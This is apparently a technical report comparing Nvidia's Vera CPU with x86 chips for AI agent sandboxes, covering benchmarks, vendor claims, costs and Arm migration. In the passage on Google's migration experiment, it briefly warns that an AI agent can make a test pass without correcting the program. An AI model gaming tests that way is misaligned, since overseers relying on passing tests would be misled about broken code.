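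In Redpanda's third test, a database query that joined four tables took 384 milliseconds on Vera and 426 on Turin, making Vera only 11% faster. Other database companies found much larger gains. Starburst reports about three times the query throughput on Vera in a comparison with Xeon 6 and Turin, and Kinetica's own benchmark ran about 2.6 times as fast on Vera as on a 96-core EPYC. These results vary too much to predict how fast an agent's queries will run on Vera without testing the database it uses.

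### Why the gains differ so much

| Tester | Work | Rival | Unit | Vera's result relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | Orchestration, plain containers | Turin | Speed on equal cores | 1.2 times |
| DeepInfra | Orchestration, plain containers | Granite Rapids | Speed on equal cores | 1.8 times |
| DeepInfra | Agents within a time limit | Three x86 chips | Agents on 20 cores | 1.3–1.6 times |
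| Perplexity | Coding tasks in sandboxes | Unnamed | Speed | 1.5 times |
| Prime Intellect | Training sandboxes | Unnamed x86 | Throughput per CPU | 1.3 times |
| Daytona | Starting 1,000 sandboxes | Unnamed x86 | Time | 8.2 times |
| Phoronix | Mixed general tests | EPYC 9575F, 64 cores | Whole chip | 1.1 times |
| Phoronix | Mixed general tests | Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | Whole chip | 1.55 times |
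| Phoronix | Compiling the Linux kernel | 128-core x86 | Per core | 2.0 times |
| Tom's Hardware | Python and memory bandwidth | Turin, Granite Rapids-AP | Test scores | Ahead |
| Moore and colleagues | Scientific programs | Granite Rapids, 96 cores | Whole chip | 1.1 times |
| ClickHouse | Database queries | Other ranked hardware | Benchmark ranking | First place |
| DuckLabs | Database queries | Xeon 6 | Median performance | 1.5 times |
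| Redpanda | Four-table join | Turin | Query time | 1.1 times |
| Redpanda | Passing data between 64 cores | Turin | Throughput | 1.7 times |

DeepInfra's results show that the choice of rival chip alone can turn a 20% gain into a twofold one. AMD's Turin line itself includes chips for different purposes. According to ServeTheHome, the 128-core EPYC 9755 boosts to 4.1 gigahertz, while faster models reach 5.0 and the densest has 192 cores. Vera will therefore look better per core against the 9755 than against a 5-gigahertz model, and better in total performance against a 64-core chip than against a 192-core one.

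Comparing performance per core instead of per chip can reverse the result. In Phoronix's tests, Vera beat the EPYC 9575F by 10%, but Vera has 88 cores and the AMD chip has 64. If the tests had kept every core busy, each Vera core would have done about 20% less work than each AMD core. By the same calculation, each Vera core would have done 2.25 times as much work as a core in the Xeon 6980P. Both figures are rough because some programs in a test set like this leave cores idle.

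Vera gains most where many cores share memory or exchange data, and least where a small program fits in the cache or the work consists of long vector calculations. Nvidia says that tuning programs for Vera can make them up to 39% faster (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*), so some of today's results may understate what the chip can do. But an agent often runs whatever packages a project needs, and its operator can't tune them all.

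### Hardware access and power

Nvidia was involved in much of this testing. It supplied the Bristol team's engineering sample, hosted Phoronix's first test and gave Redpanda early access, which led ServeTheHome to call those results "third-party (ish)". DeepInfra and Kinetica also tested early hardware. Phoronix is the clearest case of Nvidia restricting the tests. The Bristol researchers chose programs that British scientists use often, and published several results in which Vera lost. Companies that hope to sell services on Vera have less reason to publish disappointing results, so their tests as a group probably favor Nvidia.

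There is much less evidence on power than on speed. Phoronix could not measure power in May, and the Bristol team capped its board at the equivalent of 450 watts but compared speed, not energy use. For the May test, Tom's Hardware could only compare power ratings, which were 450 watts for Vera plus about 50 for its memory, and 500 watts for the Xeon without its memory. A chip can draw much more or less than its rating on a particular job.

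### Which tests support Modal's result

The evidence that Vera outperforms Intel per core is fairly strong. The gain was 2.0 times in Phoronix's kernel builds and 1.76 times in DeepInfra's orchestration test, although the two tests used different programs and machines. Modal's "up to" twofold gain is close to both.

Whether a twofold gain for a whole chip is plausible depends on how many cores the Intel chip has. Phoronix found that Vera averaged 1.55 times the performance of the 128-core Xeon, and a twofold lead per core in kernel builds works out to about 1.4 times per chip. If Modal used that Xeon and meant whole chips, its result would be well above both figures. Twice the work would be unsurprising against an 86-core Granite Rapids chip.

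The evidence that Vera's gain grows under load is more indirect. In Redpanda's tests, Vera's latency lead over Granite Rapids rose from 1.2 to 2.7 times across three setups, and Bristol measured almost twice as much memory bandwidth on Vera with every core active. DeepInfra found that Vera's slowest responses with 192 agents took about as long as the x86 chips' slowest responses with 128. These results make Modal's pattern plausible, but they come from different workloads or from tests that used only part of a chip.

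No test here supports a twofold gain over Turin for agent-like work. DeepInfra found 1.2 to 1.5 times the speed per core, and Phoronix found a 10% lead per chip over a fast 64-core model. An operator with recent AMD servers should plan on a gain in that range until its own tests show otherwise.

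## Choosing a unit of comparison: core, chip, watt or dollar

AMD says that its current Turin chips do 2.37 times as much agent work as Vera, and that Venice will do 3.30 times as much. Nvidia says that Vera is up to 1.5 times as fast as Venice. The claims don't contradict each other, because AMD compares racks that draw the same power and Nvidia compares single cores. Both companies also estimated part of their figures, which matters as much as the difference in units.

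### AMD's comparison by rack

AMD published its figures on June 9 in AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026), which argues that customers install racks with a fixed power supply and should compare those. AMD did not measure Vera. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) gives the calculation:

1. Take AMD's existing measurements of two-chip servers with Grace, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P and AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, the densest Turin.
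2. Multiply Grace's results by 1.63 to estimate Vera's. That was Vera's average lead over Grace in Phoronix's May tests.
3. Multiply the EPYC 9965's results by about 1.7 to estimate those of the 256-core Venice.
4. Estimate each server's power from its chips' ratings and other parts. A Xeon or Turin server comes out at 1.18 times the power of a Vera server, and a Venice server at 1.41 times.
5. Work out how many servers 100 kilowatts can supply, and multiply by the performance of one.

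Undoing the last step gives AMD's implied figures per server, and dividing those by the number of cores gives the figures per core.

| Performance relative to Vera | Xeon 6980P | EPYC 9965 | Venice, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100-kilowatt rack (AMD's figure) | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Per two-chip server | 1.72 | 2.79 | 4.65 |
| Per core | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.60 |

The bottom row is hard to believe. It shows every rival core beating Vera's, even though the Xeon lost to Vera per core in all the compiling and agent orchestration tests described earlier.

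The most likely cause is the factor of 1.63. Phoronix's set included programs that leave some cores idle, so its average may understate how much more work a fully loaded Vera does than a fully loaded Grace. Phoronix also tested the same Xeon, and Wccftech reports that Vera beat it by 55%. AMD used one ratio from Phoronix's results but left out this one, and its model has the Xeon server doing 72% more work than the Vera server. The two results differ by a factor of 2.7, and different workloads may explain some of that gap.

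AMD's results also depend on the workloads it chose. Its six tests cover a Java server, a web server, a database, two in-memory data stores, and an older SPEC test of integer performance. Most of these are services that surround agents, and AMD acknowledges that the set does not model an agent from start to finish. The SPEC test is the closest to what runs in a sandbox, and it showed Turin's smallest lead per rack, 1.60 times, compared with 2.93 times in the Java test.

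### What SPEC CPU 2026 measures

In July, Nvidia published better figures for Vera from SPEC CPU 2026, the latest version of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation's processor tests. Both companies quote results from its integer throughput test, which consists of 14 real programs, including the GCC compiler, the Python interpreter and cppcheck, a tool that looks for bugs in source code without running it.

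The tester runs many copies of one program at once. The score for that program is

copies × reference time / measured time

where the reference time is a fixed number of seconds that SPEC sets for each program. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 14, which keeps one very high score from dominating. In an official result from SPEC (2026), two EPYC 9965s ran 768 copies of GCC, one per thread, in 634 seconds and scored 831 on that program. Their overall score was 1,210.

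Vera's score and Venice's scores are labelled "estimates". Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* explains that the companies ran the tests but did not submit the results to SPEC, whose rules require the label in that case. The table combines those estimates with official results for the EPYC 9965 and, from SPEC (2026), the EPYC 9755. Every score is for two chips, and the last column divides it by their combined power rating.

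| Chip | Cores per chip | Score | Score per core | Power rating per chip | Score per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 88 | 925 | 5.3 | 450 W | 1.03 |
| EPYC 9755 (Turin) | 128 | 985 | 3.8 | 500 W | 0.99 |
| EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 192 | 1,210 | 3.2 | 500 W | 1.21 |
| Venice, fast version | 96 | 1,210 | 6.3 | 600 W | 1.01 |
| EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 256 | 2,070 | 4.0 | 600 W | 1.73 |

Vera performs 30% better than the 256-core Venice per core, but the Venice performs 2.2 times as well per chip. The 96-core Venice outperforms Vera both per core and per chip, though Vera performs slightly better per watt of rated power.

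These scores can also be used to check AMD's rack model. Two EPYC 9965s score 1.31 times as much as two Veras, but AMD's model fits only 0.85 times as many EPYC servers as Vera servers in a rack. The EPYC rack therefore scores 1.11 times as much as the Vera rack, instead of 2.37 times. For the 256-core Venice, the same calculation gives 1.59 times instead of 3.30. AMD's chips still lead under its own power assumptions, but by much less when a measured score replaces the estimate for Vera.

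Even the 11% lead may depend on the compiler. Official results can use compilers that chipmakers have tuned for their own products, while Nvidia compiled everything with GCC. According to ServeTheHome, two EPYC 9755s scored 898 in Nvidia's test, and the official score in the table is about 10% higher. If GCC lowered the EPYC 9965's score by as much, its lead per rack would almost disappear. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* describes merits in both methods. GCC is probably the fairer choice for agents, because they mostly install packages that others compiled in the ordinary way.

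### Nvidia's comparison by core

Nvidia's figure of up to 1.5 times comes from four SPEC programs that the company considers typical of agents' work, including compilers, code analysis and Python. The selection is reasonable for coding agents, but it raises Vera's lead over the same Venice chip, which is 1.3 times across all 14 programs. "Up to" also means that 1.5 is the best result among the four.

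A larger problem, according to a footnote, is that Nvidia had no Venice results for the individual programs. It divided AMD's overall score of 2,070 among them in the proportions it had measured on Turin, which assumes that Venice improved on Turin equally in every program. Venice has 4 megabytes of level 3 cache per core, twice as much as Turin, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. If the extra cache helps a compiler more than a chess program, Nvidia has underestimated Venice in the programs it chose.

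The score of 2,070 also belongs to the 256-core model, whose cores AMD designed to be small. A chip has a limited power budget, and each core gets less of it as the number of cores rises, so clock speeds fall. A per-core comparison with a rival's densest chip will therefore favour almost any chip with fewer cores. In AMD's own comparison, a 96-core Venice was 1.2 times as fast per core as Vera. AMD may not sell that chip in the form it tested. Tom's Hardware points out that AMD ran it at a 600-watt setting, while the fast 96-core model in its catalogue is rated at 500 watts.

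Nvidia had made a similar choice in July, when it announced a lead of 1.8 times over a 128-core Turin on agent workloads, as Futurum Group reported. ServeTheHome divided the official scores of the faster 64-core EPYC 9575F by its core count and got 4.8 to 5.0 points per core, which puts Vera 6–10% ahead.

Speed per core matters most to an operator whose customers are waiting. The agent repairing the shop's refunds can't read the test results until the tests finish, and 168 idle cores elsewhere on the chip don't make them run faster. NVIDIA shows a 33-minute coding session in which a long chain of such steps took up most of the time, with only short bursts of parallel work. Speed per core also matters for commercial software licensed by the core, such as some databases.

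Nvidia also argues that operators should buy only one kind of CPU. It cites 163,594 agent sessions, more than 97% of which had a unique pattern of steps. This doesn't show that operators should buy only one kind, because hundreds of irregular sessions on one host average out to a fairly steady load, and an operator can send urgent jobs to fast machines and the rest to dense ones. Modal plans to choose hardware by job this way.

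### From one core to a whole chip

If Nvidia's best figure is right, each Vera core does 1.5 times as much work as each core of a 256-core Venice. Vera's 88 cores then do as much as 88 × 1.5 = 132 Venice cores, so the whole Venice chip does 256 / 132 = 1.9 times as much work as the Vera chip. If we use the average per-core lead of 1.3 times instead, Venice does 2.2 times as much, which matches the ratio of the two chips' scores.

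This arithmetic assumes perfect scaling, with every core as busy and as fast as in the test. The official Turin results show how far a real chip can fall short of that. The EPYC 9965 has 50% more cores than the EPYC 9755.

| Program | 9755: time | 9965: time | Change in time per copy | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC compiler | 484 s | 634 s | +31% | +15% |
| cppcheck | 219 s | 284 s | +30% | +15% |
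| Python interpreter | 219 s | 247 s | +13% | +33% |
| All 14 programs | – | – | – | +23% |

The larger chip has 50% more cores, but its compile throughput was only 15% higher, and each compile took almost a third longer. It runs at lower clock speeds, and its cores share the same number of memory channels and less level 3 cache. Python is less affected, perhaps because more of its data fits in the cache.

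SPEC leaves out some difficulties of running agents. Its copies never wait for one another, whereas sandboxes compete for kernel locks, disks and memory. At 4 gigabytes per sandbox, running one on each of 256 cores takes a terabyte of memory, and idle sandboxes add to that.

In July, AMD measured agents' tools more directly. For *Agentic AI* (2026), it recorded the commands a model issued while completing five kinds of task and replayed them word for word, much as Modal replayed its ready-made solutions. The tasks were software development, compressing an agent's stored context, signing files, editing media, and preparing documents for search. All five ran together in equal shares. AMD added sessions until throughput stopped rising, and ran the test for 180 seconds at each number of sessions.

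| Chip | Cores | Throughput relative to the Xeon 6980P |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | 128 | 1.00 |
| EPYC 9755 | 128 | 1.30 |
| EPYC 9965 | 192 | 1.67 |
| EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 256 | 2.50 |

Within the Turin generation, 50% more cores gave 28% more throughput, close to the SPEC result. AMD did not include Vera, and it gave the Xeon ordinary DDR5 rather than the faster modules the chip accepts. It also recorded throughput at saturation without a limit on waiting time, which favors chips with many cores.

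AMD and Modal both tested Granite Rapids Xeons, so their results allow a rough comparison of Vera with AMD's chips. Whether Vera outperforms the EPYC 9965 depends on how Modal measured its twofold gain. If the gain was per core over a 128-core Xeon, one Vera chip did about 1.4 times as much work as the Xeon. The EPYC 9965 would then do 1.2 times as much work as Vera, and the 256-core Venice 1.8 times as much. If the gain was per chip over the same Xeon, Vera would do 1.2 times as much work as the EPYC 9965, and Venice would do only 1.25 times as much as Vera. Neither estimate is very reliable, because AMD and Modal ran different tasks.

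Work per chip matters to an operator that is short of rack space or network ports, or that pays staff to look after each server. The measure suits jobs where nobody is waiting for any single task, such as a nightly batch of test runs.

### Intel's count of agents

Intel also used the rack as its unit, shortly before AMD's June post. Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* reports Intel's claim that one rack of its Xeon 6+ chips will have 36,864 cores and run up to 150,000 agents. The article also criticizes AMD for using the 128-core Xeon 6980P in a density comparison, when Intel's chip designed for density has 288 cores.

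The objection is fair, but the larger chip might not have won. ServeTheHome says Intel's 288-core line has good throughput but is in a lower class for per-core speed, and it suspects that the line's top model does not beat the EPYC 9965.

Intel's figure of 150,000 agents is about four per core. Nvidia's rack of 256 Veras has 22,528 cores, and Nvidia advertises about 22,500 sandboxes, or one per core. At Intel's ratio, the same rack would hold about 92,000 agents. An advertised number of agents is useful to a buyer only if it comes with the share of time each agent is busy and the wait each one can tolerate.

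### Agents per watt

On November 5, Nvidia moved the comparison to a data center with a 100-megawatt supply. Coutand reports that Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 chip and runs agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient x86 chip. The post names neither chip and gives no power figures, workload or waiting limit. It also leaves out how Vera's speed compares with the fastest chip's and how much its efficiency differs from the most efficient chip's.

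SPEC scores can help identify the missing chips. In the next table, each chip is assumed to draw its rated power, and memory adds 35 watts for Vera and 120 for an x86 chip, in line with Nvidia's figures. The inputs for the EPYC 9575F are a rating of 400 watts and 4.9 points per core, the middle of ServeTheHome's range.

| Rival | Vera's work per watt relative to the rival's | Vera's speed per core relative to the rival's |
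|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9575F (Turin, 64 cores) | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| EPYC 9965 (Turin, 192 cores) | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Venice, fast version (96 cores) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| EPYC 9996 (Venice, 256 cores) | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Nvidia's claims fit the two Turin chips quite well, but not Venice. The 1.6 figure matches the EPYC 9575F. Against the EPYC 9965, Vera is about as efficient and 1.7 times as fast, which could reach twice as fast on programs that suit it. Nvidia's best figure against the 256-core Venice is 1.5 times the speed per core, so Venice can hardly be the chip that Vera beat by a factor of two. On these assumptions, Venice would also do about 1.5 times as much work per watt as Vera. Nvidia probably compared Vera with AMD's 2024 generation, so a buyer who can get Venice should ask for a comparison with that chip.

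The table is only a rough guide, because chips rarely draw exactly their rated power. Most sandboxes are waiting at any moment, so a host's power at light load may matter more than its power at full load. Vera would also probably do more work per watt at a power setting below the 450 watts assumed here.

Efficiency also depends on the workload. In March, NVIDIA (2026) claimed twice the efficiency of traditional CPUs in racks. In November, it claimed 2.4 times the performance per watt in OpenFOAM, a program that simulates airflow, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026). OpenFOAM benefits from Vera's memory bandwidth, so operators of coding agents shouldn't expect the same ratio.

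The ratios would be the same for one rack as for 100 megawatts. The 100-megawatt figure may also mislead, because most of the power in an AI data center goes to GPUs. If CPUs for agents used 10 of the 100 megawatts, a chip that ran 1.6 times as many agents per watt would do the same work with 6.25 megawatts, saving 3.75% of the site's power. That saving is still useful where the local grid cannot supply more, because the operator could run more GPUs with it. For an operator with power to spare, the relevant measure is the electricity bill, which is small.

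### Cost per completed task

For a server that the operator owns, the cost of one task is

(*K*/*L* + *P* × *E*) / *X*

where *K* is the purchase price, *L* the lifetime in hours, *P* the average power in kilowatts including cooling, *E* the price of a kilowatt-hour, and *X* the number of tasks completed correctly per hour. *X* should be the average over the server's life, because the peak from a benchmark would make every machine look too cheap.

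Public prices for Vera are scarce. Rallies' *Nvidia to Deliver Vera CPU in China by August*, an item on an investors' site, gives more than $20,000 per chip before discounts and roughly $10 million for a rack of 256. The rack costs about $39,000 per chip, so the boards, memory, cooling and network cost nearly as much as the chips.

The other figures here are assumptions. The x86 server costs $60,000, made up of $24,000 for two chips, $16,000 for a terabyte of memory and $20,000 for the rest. Both servers last four years, or 35,040 hours, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Vera server draws 1.2 kilowatts, and the x86 server draws 1.18 times as much, the ratio in AMD's model.

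| | Vera server | x86 server |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per hour | $2.23 | $1.71 |
| Electricity per hour | $0.12 | $0.14 |
| Total per hour | $2.35 | $1.85 |

If the x86 server completes 1,000 tasks an hour, a thousand tasks cost $1.85. The Vera server costs 1.27 times as much per hour, so it has to complete about 1,270 tasks an hour to match that cost per task. Whether it does depends on which comparison the buyer believes. For simplicity, the next table gives all the x86 servers the same price.

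| Source of the throughput ratio | Vera's tasks per hour | Cost per 1,000 tasks on Vera |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC score against the official EPYC 9965 | 764 | $3.07 |
| SPEC score against Nvidia's run of the EPYC 9755 | 1,030 | $2.28 |
| Modal, if the gain was per core over a 128-core Xeon | 1,375 | $1.71 |
| Modal, if the gain was per chip | 2,000 | $1.17 |

Vera is more expensive in the top two rows and cheaper in the others. A discount could matter as much as the choice of benchmark. If the Vera server were 25% cheaper, it would break even at about 965 tasks an hour and become the cheaper machine in the second row.

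Electricity makes up only 5–8% of these hourly costs, and doubling its price would lower Vera's break-even point from about 1,270 tasks to 1,240. Memory matters more, since a second terabyte in the x86 server would add $0.46 an hour at the assumed price, over three times the cost of the server's electricity. Buyers should therefore compare quotes with the same amount of memory, and buy only as much as their own recordings show their sandboxes need.

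The formula leaves out the cost of GPUs that sit idle waiting for the CPU. NVIDIA argues that buyers should measure the output of the whole AI system per dollar, not cores per dollar. In reinforcement learning, the cost of idle GPUs can outweigh everything above. Suppose a training run uses GPUs costing $300 an hour, and they sit idle for six minutes of each hour while tools finish. CPUs that are 1.5 times as fast would cut the wait to four minutes and save about $10 an hour, more than the full hourly cost of four Vera servers. An operator who pays by the token to call a model over the internet would not get this saving.

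For a rented server, the hourly rent replaces everything in the formula's brackets. At an assumed rent of $7 an hour, renting a Vera server would cost three times as much per hour as owning one, but the operator could return it when demand fell. Owning would be cheaper only if the operator needed the server more than about a third of the time, or somewhat more than that after adding staff and building costs.

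Moving software to Arm adds a one-time cost. If that cost were $200,000 and Vera saved 15 cents per thousand tasks, as in the third row of the table, the operator would have to run about 1.35 billion tasks to recover it, which would take 28 Vera servers four years of continuous work.

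## Moving sandboxes from x86 to Arm

Before Modal can serve customers on Vera, it has to make its image-building system and other infrastructure work on Arm, according to EconoTimes. Google and Uber, both larger than Modal, have published accounts of similar moves to other Arm chips. Google has ported about 30,000 of its more than 100,000 software packages, and Uber has moved over 2,800 services. Both had an advantage over a sandbox operator because they controlled most of the code they moved.

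### Where Google's effort went

Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, sorted the 38,156 changes that Google made to its codebase for its migration to Arm. About 84% edited build and packaging settings, often a single line at a time, and only about 1% altered program code. Google Cloud quotes an engineer as saying that "the majority of the difficulty was configs and boring stuff." At first, almost nothing in a package might build for Arm, but simple fixes to a few shared libraries often unblocked many programs at once.

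Google's engineers ported about a dozen applications by hand before they automated the work, according to Network World's *Inside Google's multi-architecture revolution*. Automated tools then made 31,984 of the changes. A sandbox operator can expect a similar pattern when porting its own software, such as the scheduler and each host's log collectors. Customers' images are harder to port because the operator usually can't edit them and can't inspect code that an agent hasn't written yet.

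### Taking stock of images and programs

The operator needs a list of its images, with the instruction sets each one supports and the CPU time it uses. Sorting the list by CPU time shows which images are worth porting first. Many images build on the same base image, so one new base may fix dozens of them.

An image's label can be wrong, for example if someone copied an x86 program into an Arm image. Every compiled Linux program starts with a header that identifies its instruction set, so a script can check for mismatches in advance. Without that check, a mismatch shows up only when someone tries to run the program and the kernel returns an "exec format error".

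The message is clear, but it may not appear until the agent has been running for several minutes. The refund agent's image, for example, might have Arm versions of the shell, compiler and test program, but include a small tool for printing receipts that exists only for x86. The agent would work normally until it ran that tool. A trial that only starts each image and runs one command would miss the problem.

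### Building one image for both chips

A multi-architecture image is two images that share one name. A short file called a manifest lists both, and each host downloads the version for its own chip, so customers can use the same name wherever their sandbox runs. If the manifest has no Arm entry, the download on an Arm host normally fails with a "no matching manifest" error.

An operator can produce the Arm version in three ways:

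- It can build on an Arm machine, which is usually the simplest method once it has one.
- It can cross-compile, which means that a compiler on an x86 machine writes Arm code. This is fast, but it fails if the build later tries to run the program it has just compiled.
- It can emulate an Arm chip on an x86 machine, with software that translates each instruction as the build runs. This needs no new hardware but can be many times slower, so a three-minute build might take half an hour.

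Uber's *Adopting Arm at Scale* describes how a build system can delay a move to Arm. More than 5,000 services relied on an image builder called Makisu, which could not build for Arm. Uber used another tool, Bazel, to make an Arm version of Makisu. But Makisu ran on a build service whose components were also built with Makisu, so engineers first had to rebuild each layer with Bazel.

Uber now builds every image on both x86 and Arm machines and merges the results. This doubled the cost of more than 400,000 builds a week, but Uber still found the move worthwhile. Some sandbox customers create a new image for almost every task, so the extra builds could use up much of the saving. The operator could wait to build the Arm version until a job first needs it, but that job would start late.

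Emulation can also run x86 programs on an Arm host, but the job runs slowly, and because it finishes without an error, nobody looks for the cause. A buyer who tested Vera with emulated x86 images would mostly be measuring the emulator. The host's process list shows when a program is being emulated, because the emulator's name (often `qemu-x86_64`) appears beside the program's. Google recompiled x86 programs instead of translating them, since a compiler can optimize for the new chip.

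### Packages that exist only for x86

Python's installer, pip, normally downloads a package that its publisher has already compiled. If the publisher offers no Arm version, pip downloads the source code and tries to compile it inside the sandbox. An installation that normally takes a few seconds can then take many minutes, or fail because the image has no compiler. The log shows a compiler error, so the missing Arm version is easy to overlook. The operator can avoid this by compiling the package once for Arm and keeping the result on its own package server.

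Some of Uber's services needed Debian Linux packages that nobody had built for Arm, and engineers spent considerable time rebuilding or replacing them one by one. Popular open-source software usually causes fewer problems. Coutand reports, for example, that ClickHouse's standard program ran on Vera without tuning. Closed-source tools are the hardest to move because only the vendor can recompile them.

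Agents add another problem because they install software as they work. An agent may follow instructions written for x86, download the wrong file, get an exec format error and spend several turns looking for another version. The task may still succeed, but it will use more model time and cost more. The operator should compare the number of turns on each chip as well as the success rate. Replaying an x86 session on Arm won't reveal this difference, because the replay repeats the recorded x86 download.

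### Tests that pass on one chip only

The same program can give slightly different answers on x86 and Arm chips. Many Arm programs multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, rounding once at the end. The x86 version may round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before the subtraction gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088.

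Real computers keep about 16 digits, so the difference is usually tiny, but a test that requires an exact match will fail. The Go language permits this single-step arithmetic, and Uber caught such differences by running its tests on both chips. The usual fix is to let the test accept a small error.

Faults in the timing between threads are rarer and harder to find. For example, one thread of the shop's program might write a refund amount and then set a flag to show that the amount is ready. On x86, other cores see the two writes in that order. On Arm, another core may see the flag first unless the program explicitly requests the order. A second thread could then read the old amount, perhaps once in a million refunds. Only 12 of Google's changes dealt with this kind of fault, partly because Google already ran tools for finding such errors. A customer without those tools may have more of these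 faults.

Christopher and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could make the repairs. They reversed 245 past fixes, and the agent solved 30% of the resulting failures. The agent used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a current agent would probably do better. A person still needs to review the repairs, because an agent can make a test pass without correcting the program.

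In reinforcement learning, an operator can keep these differences from distorting the rewards by running all attempts at a given task on the same instruction set.

### Isolation software and kernels

The isolation layer needs its own tests because it handles details that differ between the chips. x86 and Arm number system calls differently, and some older calls, such as `open`, do not exist on 64-bit Arm Linux, where programs use `openat` instead. A security filter with x86 numbers could block a harmless call or allow one it should block. If it blocks a harmless call, the program may crash with a "bad system call" message inside the sandbox but run normally outside it. Running the same image with and without isolation will show whether the filter is causing the crash.

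The kernel's page size, the smallest block of memory it allocates, can also cause problems. Pages are 4 kilobytes on x86, while Arm kernels can use 4, 16 or 64. Some programs are built for 4-kilobyte pages and crash immediately on a kernel with larger ones. Large pages can speed up programs that use a lot of memory, but they waste memory when a host runs thousands of small processes. A service that accepts customers' own images is safest with 4-kilobyte pages.

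DeepInfra ran microVMs on Vera and x86 in the same test, so the basic sandboxing technology works on Vera. Modal uses gVisor, which also supports Arm, but Modal has to test its own changes and settings.

### Why a memory snapshot cannot change chips

A memory snapshot saves a running process so that a service can continue it later without restarting the program. *How we achieved truly serverless GPUs* (Frye, Belotti and Bubna, 2026) describes how Modal does this. gVisor stops the container and writes its memory, thread states and list of open files to disk. Restoring them cuts the CPU part of start-up time to about a tenth, because the program doesn't have to load and set up its libraries again.

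The saved memory includes x86 machine code, which an Arm chip can't execute. Replacing that code with an Arm build of the same program would not help, because the threads' saved state consists of values for x86 registers (the small stores inside a core), and Arm has different registers. The memory also contains many instruction addresses, and the Arm build has different instructions at those addresses.

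Snapshots can fail even when moved between x86 machines. One type of Amazon cloud server lacks an instruction called `pclmulqdq`, so a program saved on a machine that has it may crash on that server with an illegal instruction fault. Modal therefore already needs several snapshots for a single application.

Between February and April 2026, Modal restored about 35 million copies of programs from CPU snapshots and created about a million distinct snapshots, or one for every 35 restores. If every application ran on both x86 and Arm, Modal might need twice as many snapshots and reuse each one half as often. The main file in a snapshot takes at least 100 megabytes, so another million snapshots would need at least 100 terabytes. Modal's customers use these snapshots mostly for data pipelines and job queues, so the numbers for agent sandboxes may differ.

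If a program always starts the same way, the operator can start it once on Vera and save a second snapshot. A paused agent session is harder to move because a restart would lose whatever its processes held in memory. To keep that memory, a session paused on x86 has to resume on x86. The operator could instead save only the files and restart the processes on Vera. This works for source code and documents, but the agent would have to recompile its programs and reinstall any packages that contain x86 code.

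### Sending each job to a machine that can run it

The scheduler needs a record of which instruction sets a job's image supports and where any snapshot came from. Without that information, x86 is the safe choice. A job with contradictory requirements, such as an Arm image and an x86 snapshot, may wait in the queue forever without producing an error. Google found jobs whose settings no machine could satisfy.

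Google's monitoring system compares each program's crashes and error rates on Arm with those on x86. If the program does clearly worse on Arm, the system moves it back to x86, reports a bug and tries again after 30 days. Google used this process to raise the share of one group of applications approved for Arm from 4.8% to 59.6%. It moved back 1.8% of applications in early testing and less than 0.8% in the final phase.

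Uber moved its less critical services first, and each service's test environment before its production environment. Its system returns a service to x86 automatically if performance drops or if someone deploys an image for only one architecture. Uber shifted nearly 20% of its capacity in Oracle's cloud to Arm this way without a serious incident.

A sandbox service should retry a failed job automatically only if the job has not yet changed anything outside the sandbox. If the shop's agent has already sent a customer's refund when its sandbox fails, running the whole job again on x86 could send the money twice.

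### When 15% of jobs need x86

Suppose an operator needs the capacity of 200 x86 servers, and 15% of the work runs only on x86. The table uses the hourly costs from the earlier example, $1.85 for an x86 server and $2.35 for a Vera server. It covers two readings of Modal's result, in which a Vera server does either 2 or 1.375 times the work of an x86 server.

| Fleet | Vera's throughput | Servers | Cost per hour | Saving |
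|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 x86 | – | 200 | $370 | – |
| 100 Vera | 2 times | 100 | $235 | 36% |
| 30 x86 and 85 Vera | 2 times | 115 | $255 | 31% |
| 146 Vera | 1.375 times | 146 | $343 | 7% |
| 30 x86 and 124 Vera | 1.375 times | 154 | $347 | 6% |

The mixed fleet keeps about 85% of the saving because the rest of the work costs the same as before. At the lower throughput, it saves $23 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. Paying one or two engineers to maintain both versions could cost that much.

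The x86-only share of jobs can differ from their share of the work. If 15% of jobs are x86-only and each uses three times as much CPU time as the others, they make up 35% of the work. If Vera has twice the throughput, the saving then falls from 31% to 24%.

The share of x86-only work also changes from hour to hour. If it sometimes reaches 25% of the total, the operator needs 50 x86 servers. If all the other jobs can run on either chip, 75 Vera servers are enough, because spare x86 servers can take some of those jobs when x86-only work is low, and the operator saves 27%. If the other jobs had only Arm images, the operator would need 85 Vera servers and would save 21%. Building x86 versions is therefore worthwhile even for images that run well on Vera. Google Cloud likewise says its own fleet is easier to fill when more jobs can run on several architectures.

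### Reasons to keep x86 machines

An operator that already owns x86 servers has little reason to replace them early unless it is short of power or space. In the cost example, two of them use about 28 cents of electricity an hour, while a Vera server that replaced both would cost $2.35 an hour, most of which is the purchase price. It makes more sense to buy Vera servers to add capacity and keep the old ones until the end of their service lives.

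Some customers need x86 because of where their software will run. If the online shop's servers are x86, a program that the agent compiles on Vera in the ordinary way won't start there. The agent could cross-compile it but would then need an x86 machine to test the result. Other jobs need x86 because they depend on closed-source tools or resume old sessions. Programs with long vector calculations may also run faster on AMD's chips, as the Bristol tests showed.

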